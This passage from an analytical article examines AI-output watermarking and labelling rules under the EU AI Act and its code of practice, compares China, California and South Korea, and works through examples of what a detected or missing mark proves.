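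Most users also have less reason to remove an AI mark. A Blu-ray player that detects Cinavia in a pirated film mutes the sound or stops playback, so people who watch pirated discs want to avoid it. An AI mark doesn't stop anyone from reading a text or viewing a picture, and usually leads to a label at most. Cheats and swindlers are among the people who mind that label most, so the marks people remove will tend to be the ones that would have mattered most.

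Companies also have less reason to adopt AI marks, because the marks block nothing. A manufacturer that refused to include a Cinavia detector could not get a licence to play Blu-ray discs. A company that releases a model without marking its outputs loses nothing comparable, since the model's pictures will still display on any screen. Only the law or a platform's rules can give the company enough reason to mark them.

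AI marking, however, needs far fewer companies to agree than copy control did. A few large providers produce much of the output, and they add the marks on their own servers before anyone receives it. When Anthropic switched on its text mark, it did not have to persuade device makers or wait for people to replace their players. There are also few large platforms, and they can check uploads without asking users to install anything.

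This concentration helps only while customers have no easy alternative. ChatGPT marks text by default only in the EU, so a Claude user in the United States who dislikes the mark can switch to ChatGPT. In the EU, where both mark text, a Claude user would need an open-weight model or a provider that ignores the law.

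## What the law asks of marks and what they can support

The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark their AI output, though customers give them no reason to. Under Article 50(2), anyone who provides an AI system that generates audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". Companies may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art, and the article does not specify a technique.

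The act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026) points out that the act does not define such assistance. For Serra and colleagues, editing stops being standard when it changes meaning or authenticity. Removing noise from a recording is standard editing, but cloning a voice to make someone say something new is not. By that test, a grammar check would be exempt, while a translation is harder to classify.

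The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a company that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure.

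Article 50(4) separately covers visible labels. Organisations must disclose any deepfakes they publish, and any AI text on matters of public interest that they publish without human review. The rule does not apply to people who use AI privately. If someone posts a deepfake from a personal account, the hidden mark may be the only sign of its origin that the law requires.

### What the code of practice adds

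Companies may comply in their own way, but most large developers have signed a code of practice that independent experts drafted. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, takes the view that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for most content. Signatories must therefore put both signed metadata and an invisible watermark on pictures, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs.

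Text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough for such text. One mark is also enough for certain devices that mostly give instructions and cannot export what they generate. A company may later switch to a single technique for everything if it proves to the authorities that this works at least as well.

Detectors must be free, although a company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests. Users must be able to see whether a result came from metadata or a watermark. They can also ask for a signed record with the time of the test and a hash of the content, which would help if someone later disputed the result. A company that replaces its detector must still be able to recognise its old marks, and one that stops offering a detector without replacing it must hand the detector to the authorities.

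The code lists the everyday changes that marks should survive:

- changes that leave everything in place, such as compression, noise and replacing words with synonyms
- changes that move things, such as cropping, rotation, altered pitch, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back
- conversion to analogue form and back, such as printing and scanning a picture or filming a screen

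Companies must also assess deliberate removal, copying and regeneration, and choose the attacks that seem plausible for their kind of content. But the code sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false alarm rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks against their own, and the authorities can review the results. Two companies could therefore both report "low error rates" even if one accepts a hundred times as many false alarms as the other.

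By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, but they do not have to adopt a common watermark. They can offer a standard way to send queries to the right detector, add a public *signpost* to the content to show which detector to use, build a shared detector, or find another solution that works equally well.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026). A later list has 95 signatures for the part on marking, including those of Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google has also signed. xAI, Amazon, Apple and Midjourney were not on the list in September. They may still comply with the law, but the European Commission explains that companies that do not sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and that different national authorities may assess them. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate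 but is not conclusive proof of it.

Developers of open-weight models only have to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata, and software that runs on a user's own machine may not have to protect its signing key. An early draft would have placed firm duties on signatories that supply models to other companies. The final text only encourages them to build in a mark, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) notes, because Article 50 regulates finished systems rather than models.

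### What the Commission's own studies found

The Commission ordered three studies to inform the code, one each on text, audio, and images and video, and published them on 8 May 2026. All three conclude that no single technique meets every requirement.

| Requirement | What the code asks for | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | People can use the detector and understand the result | Achievable where people have access to a detector |
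| Reliable | Low error rates on content of different lengths and kinds | Good for pictures and long, varied text, poor for short or factual text |
| Robust | Marks survive everyday changes, and companies assess attacks | Close for everyday changes to pictures, far off for reworded text and for regeneration |
| Interoperable | A common metadata standard now, and connected detectors by February 2027 | Possible only if companies agree on how to do it |

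The gap between the everyday changes listed in the code and what marks can withstand is widest for text. The list includes synonyms and paraphrasing, but in OpenAI's own tests, its text mark seldom survived when synonyms replaced a quarter of the words. OpenAI can still sign the code and release such a mark because the duty applies only as far as is technically feasible. This limit means that companies don't have to do the impossible, but also that a compliant mark may be easy to remove.

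Overall, Puccetti judges current text techniques more favourably, as effective, robust and reliable with a few weaknesses. But he completed the study in January 2026, before Anthropic and OpenAI announced their text marks, and OpenAI's later figures are better evidence of how a mark performs in a product people use.

Using two marks, signed metadata and a watermark, helps less than it might seem. Someone who wants to hide a picture's origin must defeat both, but a screenshot is enough to delete the metadata. Using both doesn't prevent forgery in text either. Puccetti explains that someone can remove the signed metadata, change the meaning of the text, and leave enough of the watermark to blame the company.

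Serra and colleagues recommend a third layer, forensic programs that look for signs of AI in unmarked content. The code makes these optional because its drafters considered them too immature to meet the law's standards.

### Requirements that conflict

Free public detectors make pictures easier to check, but they also let attackers test whether the detector finds a watermark in a picture they have altered. Fritz suggests a compromise in which platforms, and perhaps the police on request, could test for a watermark but the public could not. The code instead gives the public access to detectors for any content it may see, except ordinary text.

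The code recommends limiting the number of queries as a defence, but it requires unlimited free access for the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and several other groups. At one query a second, an attacker with this access could collect the 16,000 answers from the earlier spread-spectrum example in less than five hours.

Privacy rules make such an attack harder to spot. An operator might recognise it from thousands of nearly identical uploads, but the code requires companies to delete uploaded content immediately after the test. However, it lets them keep minimal data for a limited time to prevent abuse. That data might include a short fingerprint of each upload, which would be enough to recognise near-copies.

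If a checking service sends every paragraph to every company's detector, the false alarms add up. A signpost avoids this by pointing to a single detector. But anyone can read it, so it would reveal that a text or picture is marked, which an undetectable watermark is designed to hide. An attacker could also delete the signpost, and the checking service would have to try every detector again. The code requires that the solution not weaken the watermark, but leaves the companies to work out how.

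Companies can also avoid the problem by sharing one watermarking system. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as companies working with Google on transparency across platforms, and OpenAI already uses SynthID. As more companies rely on one system, their pictures become easier to check, but a single successful attack could affect more of them.

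Richer metadata can show how a picture was made, but can also expose the person who made it. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video evidence, objected that the code's second draft did not address privacy in signed metadata. The final version tells companies to leave out sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it, in which case data protection law applies. WITNESS had argued that this law was not enough, because people disagree about which metadata counts as personal.

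### China, California and South Korea

Other governments have divided the work differently.

| | Start | Hidden mark | Visible label | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | Text, pictures, audio and video | Deepfakes and some text on public affairs | Encouraged to keep metadata |
| China | 1 September 2025 | Metadata required, watermarks encouraged | Content that could mislead the public | Must check for metadata and label posts |
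| California | 2 August 2026 | Pictures, audio and video, but not text | Large providers must offer it as an option | Must show provenance data from January 2027 |
| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | Can replace a visible label on many outputs | Realistic deepfakes | Not covered by this act |

China's labelling measures cover more of the chain from generator to viewer. A platform that finds an AI label in a post's metadata must tell viewers that the post is AI-generated. If the metadata has no AI label but the user declares that the post is AI-generated, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform itself finds signs of AI generation, it labels the post as suspected. Viewers therefore learn how strong the evidence is. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

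The Chinese rules also forbid people to maliciously remove or forge labels, or to supply tools for doing so. Fritz thinks compulsory watermarks probably need such legal deterrents, though he notes that they are hard to enforce because a picture without its mark looks like any other. The EU's code requires signatories to have terms of use that ban tampering with metadata, and not to offer removal tools themselves. The code cannot bind independent developers of such tools.

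California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. An October 2025 amendment delayed its start from January to August 2026. The hidden disclosure it requires must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, and must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From January 2027, websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer generators that lack the required disclosures. This addresses part of the gap that the EU's code leaves for open-weight models, although it doesn't remove the models people already have.

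South Korea's AI Basic Act lets companies label many outputs with a mark that only machines can read, if they also tell the user that AI made them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far less than the EU's, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### What a detected mark and a missing mark prove

Suppose people publish a billion posts, 10% of them made by AI. Companies mark 60% of the AI posts, 80% of those marks survive, and the detector finds every surviving mark. Its false alarm rate is 1 in 10,000.

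| | AI-made | Made by people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark detected | 48 million | 90,000 | about 48.1 million |
| No mark detected | 52 million | about 899.9 million | about 951.9 million |
| Total | 100 million | 900 million | 1 billion |

About 99.8% of posts with a detected mark came from AI. A missing mark lowers the chance of AI origin only from 10% to about 5.5%, because 52 million of the 952 million posts without a mark still came from AI.

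The first result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. At 1 in 100, the rate in OpenAI's published text tests, the detector would flag 9 million human posts, and only 84% of flagged posts would be AI-made. The same would happen with a perfect detector if people had used AI to retouch 1% of the human posts and viewers took the mark to mean that AI had made them up. A label that reads "made or edited with AI" would still be correct for the retouched posts.

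The result for missing marks depends on who made the content. Suppose a million of the AI posts are meant to deceive, and their makers use unmarked models or remove the marks, so only 5% carry one. The detector then flags 50,000 deceptive posts and misses 950,000. Only about one in a thousand of the marks it finds is on a deceptive post.

Suppose a journalist thinks there is a 50% chance that a damaging video of a politician is an AI fake, and a detector finds no mark. If fakes carried marks as often as ordinary users' AI outputs do, that chance would fall to 34%. If only 5% of fakes carry a mark, it falls to about 49%, so the result provides almost no information about whether the video is fake.

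Finding a mark would raise the chance that a video is fake to 99.8% if all errors were accidental. But someone who wants to discredit a genuine video can forge a mark on it or run it through an AI editor that adds one. If that happens to 1% of the genuine videos in such disputes, a video with a detected mark is fake only about 83% of the time.

### Which uses a mark can support

A mark is most useful where errors do little harm and few people have a reason to remove or fake it. The uses below are listed from strongest to weakest.

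| Use | Cost of a missed mark | Cost of a false or misread mark | Reason to remove or fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Some AI content stays in | Some human content drops out | Very little |
| Labelling ordinary posts | A post has no label | An annoyed author | Little |
| Research on how AI content spreads | An undercount | Small errors in the totals | Little, except in studies of deception |
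| Academic discipline | A cheat escapes | Punishment of an honest student | Strong reason to remove |
| Court evidence | No help in exposing a fake | Doubt about a genuine recording, or blame for the wrong person | Strong reason to do both |
| Election deepfakes | Voters may believe a fake | Voters may dismiss a genuine recording | Strong reason to do both, with little time to check |

In the example, a company that dropped all marked posts from its training data would cut the AI share from 10% to 5.5% and lose only one human post in 10,000. It could accept a false alarm rate of 1% to catch weaker marks, since losing 1% of the human posts would do little harm. The main obstacle is getting access to other companies' detectors, especially for text.

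Labelling ordinary posts works well if platforms add a label when they find a mark and otherwise make no claim. A badge saying "no AI detected" would be wrong for 52 million posts, including nearly all the deceptive ones.

Researchers can correct for AI posts that a detector misses if they know what share it misses. If the detector flags 4.8% of all posts, and 48% of AI posts carry a detectable mark, then AI posts make up 10% of the total. If researchers know only that the share with a detectable mark is between 30% and 60%, the total could be anywhere from 8% to 16%. A new law can also distort the trend. If it raised the share with a detectable mark from 48% to 60%, AI content would appear to grow by a quarter even if people posted no more of it. Marks are better suited to tracking how a marked picture spreads than to counting all AI pictures.

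If a university tested 10,000 essays written without AI, a false alarm rate of 1% would implicate 100 students, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would implicate one. The stricter test would miss more marks in short or edited essays. Even a perfect test could not show how a student used Claude. The student may only have had it translate the essay, which the university's rules may allow. A mark can therefore justify asking for drafts or talking to the student, but not a punishment by itself.

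Courts are better equipped than universities to examine a mark, because both sides can call experts and the code's signed test records show which file was tested. A detected mark could support a claim that a recording came from an AI system, if other evidence rules out forgery and innocent editing. But a recording isn't proven genuine just because it has no mark. The original file, a signature from the camera or a witness would be better evidence that a photograph is genuine.

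Marks are least dependable for election deepfakes. They can quickly expose a careless fake, and a journalist should check for them. But a deceiver can choose a model that doesn't mark its outputs, and a false claim may reach many voters before anyone finds out where it came from. The journalist in the example would still have to find the video's source and check whether the event happened.

### The case for and against compulsory marks

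The best argument for a legal duty to mark AI outputs is that it covers, with little burden, the many people who have no reason to hide their use of AI. Puccetti finds that marking text takes little computing power compared with generating it and does not significantly lower its quality. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, likewise reports that experts reject claims that watermarks degrade AI writing. Without a law, a company that marks its output risks losing customers to one that does not.

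A duty to mark AI outputs also makes deception harder. Someone who could have used the most convenient chatbot now has to rewrite its text, find a removal tool or switch to an unmarked model. Determined deceivers will do this, but some lazy or unskilled ones may not. The Commission defends the duty as a way to reduce deception and maintain trust in online information. WITNESS wanted stronger rules for open-weight models and public reporting.

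The most serious objection to marks is that they may make unmarked fakes more convincing. Suppose the law raises the share of AI posts that companies mark from 60% to 90%, and 80% of the marks still survive. The chance that an ordinary unmarked post came from AI falls from 5.5% to about 3%, so people have more reason to trust such posts. But deceivers, the main people the law is meant to stop, still avoid marks, and their fakes benefit from the added trust.

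Some evidence for this effect comes from a related field. In 2020, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines made readers slightly more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. They tested warnings about truth rather than AI labels, so the size of the effect may differ. AI labels may mislead people more in one respect, because an AI picture can illustrate a true story and an unaltered photograph can carry a false caption.

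Other critics doubt that the duty informs people at all. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that a provider can comply fully even if someone who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Meta, by contrast, warned when it signed the code that a growing array of labels could end up "overwhelming people" and burden companies with more complicated rules, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Google also warned about added complexity when it signed. Both companies have an interest in lighter regulation, but too many labels could plausibly lead people to ignore them.

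Slaughter and May ask who is liable if someone removes a robust mark from a deepfake and spreads the video. The AI company, the platform or only the person who removed the mark could be liable. Holding the AI company responsible for every removal would require marks that are harder to remove than current techniques can produce. If the company bore no responsibility, it would have little reason to improve a weak mark, and weak marks are hard to identify because the code sets no minimum detection rates.

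The two sides disagree most about how people will read a missing mark, something lawmakers and platforms can influence. The code requires results that people can easily understand, but it does not prescribe the wording when a detector finds nothing. "No mark found; AI may still have made this" would be accurate, but "Not AI" would give the false assurance that critics fear, because a missing mark is only weak evidence that AI was not used.
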